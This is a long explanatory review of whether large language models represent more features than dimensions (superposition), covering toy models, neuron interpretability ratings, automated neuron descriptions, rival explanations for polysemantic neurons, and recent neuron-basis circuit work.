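# Empirical Evidence of Superposition in Large Language Models

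## What superposition is and what would count as evidence of it

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Superposition matters most to researchers who study what goes on inside large language models. They could list a model's features by examining its neurons one at a time if each neuron represented one feature, but they need another method if the model packs many features into fewer neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data do pack features in this way. Researchers can only find out whether language models trained on real text do the same, in which parts and to what degree, by testing those models.

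### Tokens, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer, the network design behind current language models, keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, process each token separately. They multiply the vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix to get the result that is added to the stream. Each output of the nonlinear function is called an MLP neuron. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 3,072 of these neurons in each of its 12 layers. The numbers a part of the model produces for a token are called that part's activations, and the width of a vector space is its number of dimensions.

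Researchers have not agreed on what a feature is. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, define it as an interpretable property of the input that most humans would recognise. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define it as a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, partly to allow for properties that humans do not yet understand. The definition matters because superposition is a claim about the number of features, which depends on what counts as one.

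Most of the tests assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If feature i has the value f_i and the direction w_i, the activation vector is the sum h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … over all the features. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of h with w_i. This gives the feature's own value plus a false contribution, called interference, from every other active feature whose direction is not at right angles to w_i. A space of m dimensions has only m directions at right angles to each other, so with more than m features some interference is unavoidable. Representing the extra features can still be worth the interference, because high-dimensional spaces hold exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles, and most features are absent from most text, so two overlapping features seldom disturb each other.

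If one rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted the weights that read from it and write to it, the model would be practically the same, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. Neurons are different because an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. This encourages features to align with individual neurons during training, which makes it more surprising when they don't.

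### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has two features stored in a single number. In this example, each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and each is present 1% of the time, independently of the other. The layer stores their difference, h = f1 − f2. A later layer reads them back with ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU(h) gives the first feature and ReLU(−h) gives the second.

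| f1 | f2 | How often | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99% | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong, because the two features cancel and both look absent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this with giving the whole dimension to the first feature and dropping the second. Dropping the second feature causes one error on 1% of inputs, while sharing the dimension causes two errors, one per feature, on 0.01% of inputs. The expected error from sharing is therefore fifty times smaller. Sharing has the lower expected error whenever each feature is present less than half the time.

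No linear readout recovers f1 as well as the ReLU does. The best linear guess at f1 is h/2 + 0.01, which is 0.51 when only the first feature is present and −0.49 when only the second is. This guess accounts for exactly half of the variance in f1, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout accounts for about 99%. Applying a threshold to the linear guess would remove most of the error, but a threshold is itself a nonlinearity. So a feature may still be present in a model's activations even if a linear readout fitted to them scores badly.

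This example satisfies the definition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto et al., 2026), under which features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each of them to a stated accuracy. The definition does not require more features than dimensions, so that needs a separate check. Prieto and colleagues also point out that when features tend to occur together, their directions can overlap so that each reinforces the reading of the other, which means interference is not always noise.

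A network can learn codes like this through training alone. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two opposed pairs like the pair above. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

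These are cases of bottleneck superposition, in which the layer only has to hold features that already exist. The residual stream is the natural place to look for it. Neuron superposition is more demanding because the layer has to compute more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues also produced this on a small scale, in a network with 40 neurons trained to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. Once the inputs were rare enough, the network handled more than 40 of them. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the nonlinear function adds a kind of interference that theorists understand less well, so evidence for one type of superposition does not carry over to the other.

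### Local facts and a global claim

Polysemanticity and distributed representation are often used as synonyms for superposition, but they mean different things. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. A distributed representation is a feature represented by a combination of neurons rather than a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues call both notions local because a researcher can demonstrate them on a single neuron or feature. Superposition is global because it depends on how many features the whole layer represents. A neuron that responds to dice and to poetry is polysemantic whatever the rest of the layer does, but finding one doesn't tell us whether the layer represents a thousand features or a million. Showing superposition conclusively requires identifying more features than the layer has dimensions.

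A layer can have more features than neurons, neurons that respond to several features, and features that spread over several neurons, but these three properties don't always occur together. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating the representation by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features and spreads each feature over both neurons. There are still only two features in two dimensions, at right angles. Gurnee and colleagues describe a case with 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Those 100 neurons represent 200 features, and no feature spreads over several of them. The model can distinguish a neuron's two features because it already represents what kind of text it is processing. Having more features than neurons must make some neurons polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons can also occur in a layer with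 enough neurons for every feature.

For one MLP layer of GPT-2, a direct demonstration would require 3,073 features, one more than the layer has neurons, each recoverable from the activations and none just a combination of others. Researchers seldom have such a list, so they instead argue about how many features there must be. Gurnee and colleagues argue that GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons, which number about 5 million. The argument is persuasive about scale, but its weakness is that it counts each person as a feature, when a model might represent a person through a combination of more general properties.

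An observer may be able to read information from a model that the model itself does not use. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, a decoder does better than a guess that ignores the activations. Claims that the model uses a feature are near the top and require an intervention such as ablation, in which the researcher switches off part of the model and checks whether its output changes as expected.

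### The 2022 predictions

Elhage and colleagues ended their paper by comparing the toy networks with real ones, and they listed four similarities. Many real networks have polysemantic neurons. Clean and polysemantic neurons often sit in the same layer, as they did in one of the toy models. In the image classifier InceptionV1, later layers have more polysemantic neurons, which fits if later layers detect rarer things. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues tentatively suggested that this layer works out which meaning a token has ("die" is a word in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans), and that each such meaning is rare. They expected superposition, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to real models, but were much less sure about the pentagons and the rest of the geometry.

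These four points were weak evidence of superposition. Researchers had already observed them, so the toy models fitted known facts more than they predicted new ones. The paper does make one new prediction, that mixture-of-experts models should show less superposition, because they activate only a few blocks of neurons for each token and can therefore give a rare feature its own neuron. Four years later, a survey by Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. The larger problem is that all four points concern polysemantic neurons, which have possible causes other than superposition. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

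### Rival explanations

Rotation is the simplest way for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition. The features are orthogonal, and there are no more of them than dimensions, but they don't line up with individual neurons. In an MLP the nonlinear function should discourage this, though mixing can be useful there. Since xy = ((x+y)² − (x−y)²)/4, a layer that multiplies two numbers benefits from neurons that respond to x+y and to x−y. Anyone who varied x and y one at a time would call all of those neurons polysemantic, even though the layer has only two quantities to represent.

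A single rotation can give every feature its own axis if the features are merely rotated relative to the neurons, but not if they are in superposition. Without finding that rotation, one can still test whether individual neurons are meaningful. Gurnee and colleagues found that single neurons detected two-word phrases such as "social security" better than random mixtures of neurons did. This makes an arbitrary rotation unlikely, but it doesn't show how many features there are.

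Composition is harder to exclude. Olah (2023) explains it in *Distributed Representations* with coloured shapes, an example from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen objects. A layer could use sixteen neurons, one for each object, or eight, one for each colour and each shape. It could also number the objects in binary with only four neurons, which is the most extreme form of superposition, but then it could not represent two objects at once. If a researcher looks for the sixteen objects in the eight-neuron code, they will find sixteen directions in eight dimensions. This looks like superposition, but the layer has only eight features. Olah also describes the opposite mistake. In the sixteen-neuron code, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) will detect "red" even though no red feature exists.

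The pattern of overlaps distinguishes composition from superposition. In composition, the direction for "red triangle" will overlap with the directions for "red square" and "blue triangle" but not with the one for "blue square", and switching off "red" will affect every red object. In superposition, the directions for unrelated features also overlap.

A researcher may also mistake one broad property for several narrow ones. A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons is a cutlery neuron, and Gurnee and colleagues call such neurons faceted to distinguish them from polysemantic ones. They admit that no formal test separates the two, because somebody has to judge whether the things a neuron responds to share a meaning. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) found a case where researchers can do better than rely on judgement. Neurons that respond to "bank" in both the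 financial and the riverside sense look polysemantic, but they may just be detecting the word.

To separate the two readings, Ait Hou and Hwa compared activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word but not a meaning, and for pairs that shared a meaning but not a word. In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the shared word produced more overlap. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. It is less clear how much this effect inflated older counts of polysemantic neurons. When they corrected for it in GPT-2, about 10% of the neurons previously counted as polysemantic no longer qualified, averaged over the layers. The correction covered only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word, so the true share could be higher. A superposed neuron should still respond to unrelated inputs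 that share neither a word nor a meaning.

The last rival explanation is that neurons become polysemantic by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so no features had to share a neuron. Before training, the weights are random, and one neuron is sometimes the best match for two features. Training then strengthens whatever match is already strongest, so the neuron can end up representing both. For n features and m neurons, any two features start on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and in about half of those cases they have opposite signs and can coexist there. That makes roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons. With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096, and the trained networks followed it well. But no two features ever appeared together in the training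 data, so sharing a neuron didn't hurt performance. Features in real text do sometimes appear together, so the formula may well overstate how many polysemantic neurons arise by chance in language models.

Geometry alone cannot distinguish superposition from chance sharing. Two features that share a neuron by chance have opposite signs on it, which gives the same code, h = f1 − f2. This code meets Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition even though the layer has spare dimensions. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to count the features or test how sharing changes as the layer widens. For a fixed set of features, chance sharing falls in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, even when there are already more neurons than features. However, a wider language model may also represent more features, so the comparison only works if researchers track the same features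 across models.

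## Counting neurons that respond to unrelated things

The oldest test for superposition in language models examines one neuron at a time. A researcher runs the model over a large collection of text, records the neuron's activation on every token, and collects the passages where it is most active. Someone reads those passages and writes a short description of what they have in common, such as "terms related to reinforcement learning". In more careful versions, the researcher also checks how well the description predicts the neuron's activations on other text. If no single description fits, the neuron counts as polysemantic.

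The number of neurons found to respond to unrelated things depends heavily on the researcher's method. A neuron's top passages show only what activates it most strongly, so sampling weaker activations too can reveal other uses. A rater who spends two minutes on each neuron will miss patterns that a more patient rater would see, and people and language models differ in how readily they group things into one category. The researcher also has to choose a threshold. One could accept that a neuron has a single concept if one rule covers 80% of its top passages, whatever the other 20% contain, or one could count every pattern that appears three times.

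### Patterns per neuron

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, counted the patterns in the text that most activated individual neurons. They studied a 247-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, ran the model over every sentence in the training data, and kept the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. For each neuron, one graduate student in language processing listed the patterns they saw in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for all 160 neurons, and an average of 3.6 per neuron. Most patterns in the lower nine layers were superficial, often just a shared last word, while those in the upper layers were more often topics.

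The figure of 3.6 doesn't directly measure polysemanticity, because the students didn't have to judge whether a neuron's patterns were unrelated. Geva and colleagues print all 25 beginnings for only one neuron, and its two patterns overlap. The first pattern covers the 21 beginnings that end with the word "press". The的second, about news and the press, covers four beginnings, of which three also end with "press" and one ends with "news". The remaining three beginnings fit neither pattern. This neuron has two patterns by the rule of three, but the first covers 84% of its top passages, so the neuron would pass an 80% threshold for having one concept.

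### Ratings under a different activation function

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which appeared a few months before *Toy Models of Superposition*, used an 80% threshold. It tested whether a different nonlinear function, SoLU, would make neurons easier to understand. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax, a share of the layer's total that grows steeply with the size of the input. If one neuron receives 4 and three others receive 0, the 4 passes almost unchanged. If all four receive 1, each shrinks to a quarter. SoLU therefore suppresses a feature that is spread over many neurons but leaves one with its own neuron almost unchanged.

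Three raters, who had also co-written the paper, judged neurons from SoLU models and ordinary models without knowing which kind each neuron came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages and had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons passed. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33% and 42%. The raters judged 60 neurons from each model, so this last difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

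One rater passed only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40%, apparently because the first was less willing to ignore weak activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the measure, since a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when less active.

The paper's performance results are better evidence about superposition than its ratings. SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Rescaling the layer's output to a standard size removed the loss, but it also enlarges the spread-out features that SoLU has just shrunk. One author sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the rescaling, far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text, though he did not sort the passages blind. Elhage and colleagues took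 the results as moderate evidence for superposition, because performance fell when they obstructed it and recovered when they allowed it again. This is a better test than reading neurons because it changes the model. However, it only suggests that models need features spread over several neurons, and such features don't have to outnumber the neurons. The rescaling may also have helped training for ordinary reasons.

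### Descriptions written by a language model

People can only read a few hundred neurons this way. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. GPT-4 read the passages that activated a neuron most strongly, with the activation on each token, and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

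Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had explanations that accounted for more than half of the variance in their activations, which corresponds to a score of about 0.7. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that the explanations for over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

The scores also depend on the passages used for the test. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that most neurons are rarely active on random text, which leaves little to correlate. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of top and random passages. The mixture gives higher scores, but it mostly tests the neuron behavior that GPT-4 has just described.

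The other 98.3% of neurons are not necessarily polysemantic. A neuron can score badly because GPT-4 described it badly, and OpenAI found that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. Scores rose when GPT-4 revised its descriptions after looking for counterexamples, and when a more capable model wrote the descriptions. GPT-4 may also have predicted a neuron's activations badly from a good description. Some neurons may represent a single concept that people have no word for. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower in larger models, which could mean that those neurons are more polysemantic or just that their concepts are harder to put into words.

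One experiment suggests that GPT-4's weakness doesn't account for all the low scores. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in the activation space of one layer, had GPT-4 describe what activated each direction, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, while the neurons of that layer scored 0.147. GPT-4 could evidently describe some directions well. But the search optimised the same score used to evaluate the directions, so it found ones that are easy to describe, which the model may not use.

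Better explainers have since raised the scores a lot. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the AI research organisation Transluce described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. Candidates for the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about technical information and official documents scored 0.01, one about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Anyone who had tried only the first two would probably have called this neuron polysemantic.

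On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61. A human expert, who could revise descriptions after checking their scores, averaged 0.55. The average in Bills and colleagues' work was 0.151, but besides using a different explainer, Choi and colleagues used different text and trained the model that guesses the activations on descriptions much like the ones it had to judge. When they replaced it with one without this training, as in the earlier work, the automated descriptions averaged 0.38 and the human ones 0.34. So about half of the apparent gain depends on which model guesses the activations. The rest is still substantial, especially as Llama has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and scores in the earlier work fell as models got larger.

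Choi and colleagues also described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which can hide polysemanticity. Neurons in Llama can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. One neuron is most positive on text about the east coast and the eastern Sierra, and most negative on text about the Pacific Northwest. These two meanings are related, but a neuron with unrelated positive and negative meanings could also get two excellent descriptions, and the scores would not show that it was polysemantic.

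High scores are not entirely reliable either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether neurons described by Bills and colleagues were active on all the text that fitted their descriptions and on no other text. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and they had little or no success in predicting the effects of intervening on the neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) found that many common scores don't change even after massive changes to the labels marking where a concept is present, so a vague description can do well on them. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single description of a neuron with several uses is likely to be vague, and its method writes a separate description for each group of activating passages.

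### What the top passages hide

The passages that activate a neuron most can seem to share one concept even when the neuron responds to several. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) called this an interpretability illusion. They studied BERT, a language model from 2018, and found that a neuron's top sentences could seem to represent one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. Each dataset covers only a small part of the language, so its top sentences tend to reflect whichever of the neuron's concepts is common there. A rater who sees only one dataset will count such a neuron as monosemantic.

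Bolukbasi and colleagues also showed that random directions, each a mixture of many neurons, looked coherent about as often as single neurons did. A coherent list of top passages is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. A likely reason is that similar texts produce similar activations, so the texts furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Single neurons did beat random mixtures in Gurnee and colleagues' test with two-word phrases, but reading top passages isn't sensitive enough to show the difference.

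Similar problems occur in modern models. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons in Llama that were active on non-biblical text, and they warn that the behaviour being explained sometimes depends on a neuron's weaker activations. Their scores would rarely reflect these weaker activations, because they tested each description on the 20 passages that activated the neuron most strongly and only 5 random ones.

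### Shared words and shared meanings

Raters can also overcount. The "press" neuron in Geva and colleagues' model is active both when a player has to press a button and when somebody talks to the press. A strict rater would record two unrelated concepts, but the neuron may just detect the word "press".

Ait Hou and Hwa, who found that a shared word produces more overlap in neurons than a shared meaning, also measured where in the model this effect is strongest. They used 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs from text in which people had labelled the sense of each word. Their ratio is the extra overlap from sharing a word rather than a meaning, divided by the difference in overlap between sentences that share both and sentences that share neither. At 0, word and meaning matter equally, and at 1, the word accounts for everything. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the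 last. The problem is therefore worst in the earliest layers, where *Toy Models of Superposition* placed the most polysemantic neurons.

Among pairs of passages that activated the same supposedly polysemantic neuron, about 57% shared a word but not a concept. That figure covers only ambiguous words, so it doesn't measure how much of all polysemanticity is spurious. After Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for shared words, about 10% of neurons lost the polysemantic label. The two figures are compatible because a neuron can lose half of its evidence and still respond to unrelated things in the other half.

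A neuron that responds equally to two senses of "bank" could be detecting the word itself or combining two meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa provide partial evidence that such neurons detect words. They selected neurons for responding reliably to one word, without using the sense labels, and found that 67% responded similarly to its different senses while 0.1% clearly distinguished them. They also switched off different groups of neurons in GPT-2. Switching off neurons that responded more strongly to one sense of a word made the model worse at predicting sentences with that sense and barely affected the other. Switching off neurons that responded similarly to both senses had little effect on either. This fits word detection better than combined meanings, although the effects were small and the model could also have spare copies of both meanings elsewhere.

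### From polysemantic neurons to superposition

The counts rule out the possibility that every neuron has one meaning that a person could state in a sentence. About two thirds of the neurons in ordinary models failed even the lenient 80% rule. But the counts are poor evidence of how many features a layer represents. Geva and colleagues' figures imply about 14,700 patterns in a layer of 4,096 neurons if no pattern occurs on more than one neuron, but only about 3,700, fewer than the number of neurons, if each pattern occurs on four. Reading ten neurons per layer can't distinguish these cases. Features that are merely rotated relative to the neurons would also produce high counts, which is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of features and not by what neurons respond to.

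A low count of these neurons would not refute superposition either. In the SoLU models, more neurons appeared to respond to a single concept, but other features seem to have survived as weak activations spread over the layer. Such features may never show up in the passages that activate any neuron most strongly, so the count could miss them.

Recent work has tended to make neurons look easier to interpret. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds them close in interpretability to the units of learned dictionaries. Researchers at the company Goodfire concluded in late 2026 that most neurons have one main role, but they looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output rather than what activates it.

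## Judging neurons by what they contribute to the output

In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers returned to studying single neurons. They focused on what a neuron adds to the residual stream and how later parts of the model use it, and less on how varied the text that activates it looks. They gave more weight to strong activations, which change the output more, and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Neurons look much easier to interpret by this standard. It is less clear how much this counts against superposition, because a layer of interpretable neurons can still represent more features than it has neurons.

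### Inside a gated neuron

The neurons of GPT-2 apply a nonlinear function to a single number. Llama and Qwen, the model families in most of the newer work, use a gated design called SwiGLU. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with two learned vectors, which gives a gate value g and an "up" value u. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)),

and it adds a × w to the residual stream. The vector w is the neuron's output vector, and it is the same for every token. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, so a strongly negative gate value almost shuts the neuron off.

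| g | u | SiLU(g) | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.8 | 11.8 w |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.8 | −11.8 w |
| −4 | 3 | −0.07 | −0.2 | −0.2 w |
| −4 | −3 | −0.07 | 0.2 | 0.2 w |

In the first two rows the gate is open, and the neuron moves the stream a long way either along w or in the opposite direction, depending on the sign of u. Neurons in Llama can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles, or sides. The last two rows show the weak activations that get through when the gate is closed.

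The output of such a neuron is easier to study than its input. Finding what activates a neuron requires searching a huge range of text, but each neuron has only one output vector. Researchers read this vector with a lens, which *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines as anything that turns activations into output that people can more or less interpret, usually a distribution over tokens. The simplest, the logit lens, multiplies the vector by the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "John" gets the highest score, the neuron pushes the model towards outputting "John".

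The logit lens does not account for what later layers do to the vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead use the J-lens, or Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that gives how much each number in a later vector changes in response to a small change in each number in an earlier vector. A lens built on it can therefore take the later layers into account, at least for small changes.

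### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a set of model parts that together carry out a task, such as choosing between "is" and "are". It is sparse if it has few parts, and faithful if the model still does the task in much the same way with the other parts switched off. Earlier work had found that circuits made of neurons had to be larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a set of directions and reconstructs each activation by adding up a few of them.

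In November 2025, the Transluce paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) closed this gap with two changes to the method. Its neuron circuits were as small and as faithful as those made from sparse autoencoders. For subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. On a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons handled single steps, and the researchers could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

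This is good evidence that the features behind these tasks don't spread thinly over a whole layer. It is weaker evidence on whether the neurons have other jobs, because a circuit shows what a neuron does in one task, and a neuron in superposition would do an unrelated job in some other text. The choice of neurons also matters. In *do we need sparsity afterall*, an informal study of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, neurons in general were active above the study's threshold on 10–25% of tokens and were hard to interpret. Those with the largest estimated effect on the output behaved in a more orderly way. They could still look polysemantic on a single prompt, but became easier to interpret when the study compared prompts that differed only slightly.

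### A different cause of polysemantic neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, goes further and disputes that superposition explains polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2023 work in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the image-classifier circuit that introduced the idea of superposition to the field. In that circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata now thinks he and Olah misinterpreted it, because no later neuron extracts the car feature from that combination.

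He presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron sides have one main job, often with small offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. He contrasts these results with *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic study in which the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

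Cammarata calls his alternative recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one concept and extends to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the finished neuron, "iy" and "do it yourself" would look like unrelated triggers. If superposition were the cause, the pairing would be close to arbitrary, because any two features that seldom interact can share a neuron with little interference. In Cammarata's account, each new concept is related to the previous one, so one can explain the pairing by following the neuron through training.

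The two accounts also differ about what happens when a network has too few neurons. Superposition predicts that unrelated concepts will share neurons. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1, an image classifier, over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller networks used coarser concepts, such as a neuron for cars in general instead of neurons for many specific kinds of car. Changing the architecture while keeping InceptionV1's size and training data made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

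That removes one of the four similarities between toy and real networks that Elhage and colleagues relied on. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent a much larger number of rare things than an image classifier does.

Recursive generalization also doesn't determine how many features there are. If later layers respond in the same way to "iy" and to "do it yourself", the neuron represents one feature that covers an unusual set of inputs. If they use other neurons to tell the two apart, it represents two features, regardless of the order in which it learned them. Recursive generalization could still produce superposition, if it led a layer to represent more features than it has neurons.

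Another difficulty is hindsight, because people easily find links between things once they know that the things share a neuron. One check is to have raters judge whether pairs of uses are related without knowing which pairs come from the same neuron. Following the neuron through training, as Cammarata did with "iy", protects against hindsight better than judging the finished neuron, although somebody still has to decide whether each step is small.

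### Switching off the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) is the technical companion to the essay. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons called experts. The paper tests for three ways neurons could be bad units of analysis. Neurons might have no identifiable role of their own, they might respond strongly to inputs too mixed for any short description, or they might be hard to describe precisely enough to predict their behavior.

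To test the first possibility, they kept only the 320 strongest activations in each layer for each token, out of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, and set the other 92.2% to zero. Work on the SoLU models had left a suspicion that many features survive as weak activations spread over a layer. Removing all the weak activations should destroy such features, but it raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9% on average.

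For the second possibility, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's strong activations and which later neurons those activations affected. They then grouped these small circuits into "modes". A neuron that is active on two topics has one mode if it has the same role in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, and the rest had a few. They used random directions as a baseline, which was sensible given Bolukbasi and colleagues' results with such directions.

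For the third, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Text written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% accuracy overstates how precisely a description picks out the passages that activate a neuron. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both on passages that activate the neuron and on those that don't. In 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would usually flag the right one, along with about 50 wrong ones. Detection against random text mostly shows that a description is roughly right.

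A harder test used the descriptions to repair the model. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, had a model simulate its activation on each token from the description, and substituted the simulated values for the real ones. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The result is more convincing because it checks the description against the neuron's effect on the model, where descriptions from 2023 had done badly.

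None of these tests requires a neuron to have a single meaning, because a description that lists two unrelated triggers can still predict the neuron's behavior well. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that they found a small set of functions for each neuron.

### The choice of model

A mixture-of-experts model is a poor place to look for evidence against superposition, because Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would show less of it. Clean neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would therefore fit the theory of superposition as well as they fit Cammarata's. His report that ordinary models look roughly the same is stronger evidence against the theory, but it relies on the preliminary audits.

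*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on 28 November, found that the sparsity figure depends on which neurons are counted. Besides the experts chosen for each token, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When the shared expert is counted too, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough for the same 2.9% rise in loss. These shares are still small, but the reply also compared 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons per token in absolute terms.

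The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only cookery text to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to be about cookery. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective on the resulting groups of tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the text. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

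### One neuron, two facts

Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, give an example that shows why the two ways of judging neurons give different results. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but in both cases it adds the token "John" to the residual stream. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the vector it adds is −w. "John" does not appear in the neuron's automated description from 2024, which covers only what activates it.

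This neuron merges two conditions into one output, so it is not evidence of superposition. In the code h = f1 − f2, a later layer can recover both features from the shared number. But a later layer cannot recover from a push towards "John" whether the prompt was about passwords or the New Testament, and it does not have to. If such neurons are common, earlier counts of polysemantic neurons would have included many of them, which is a serious criticism of those counts.

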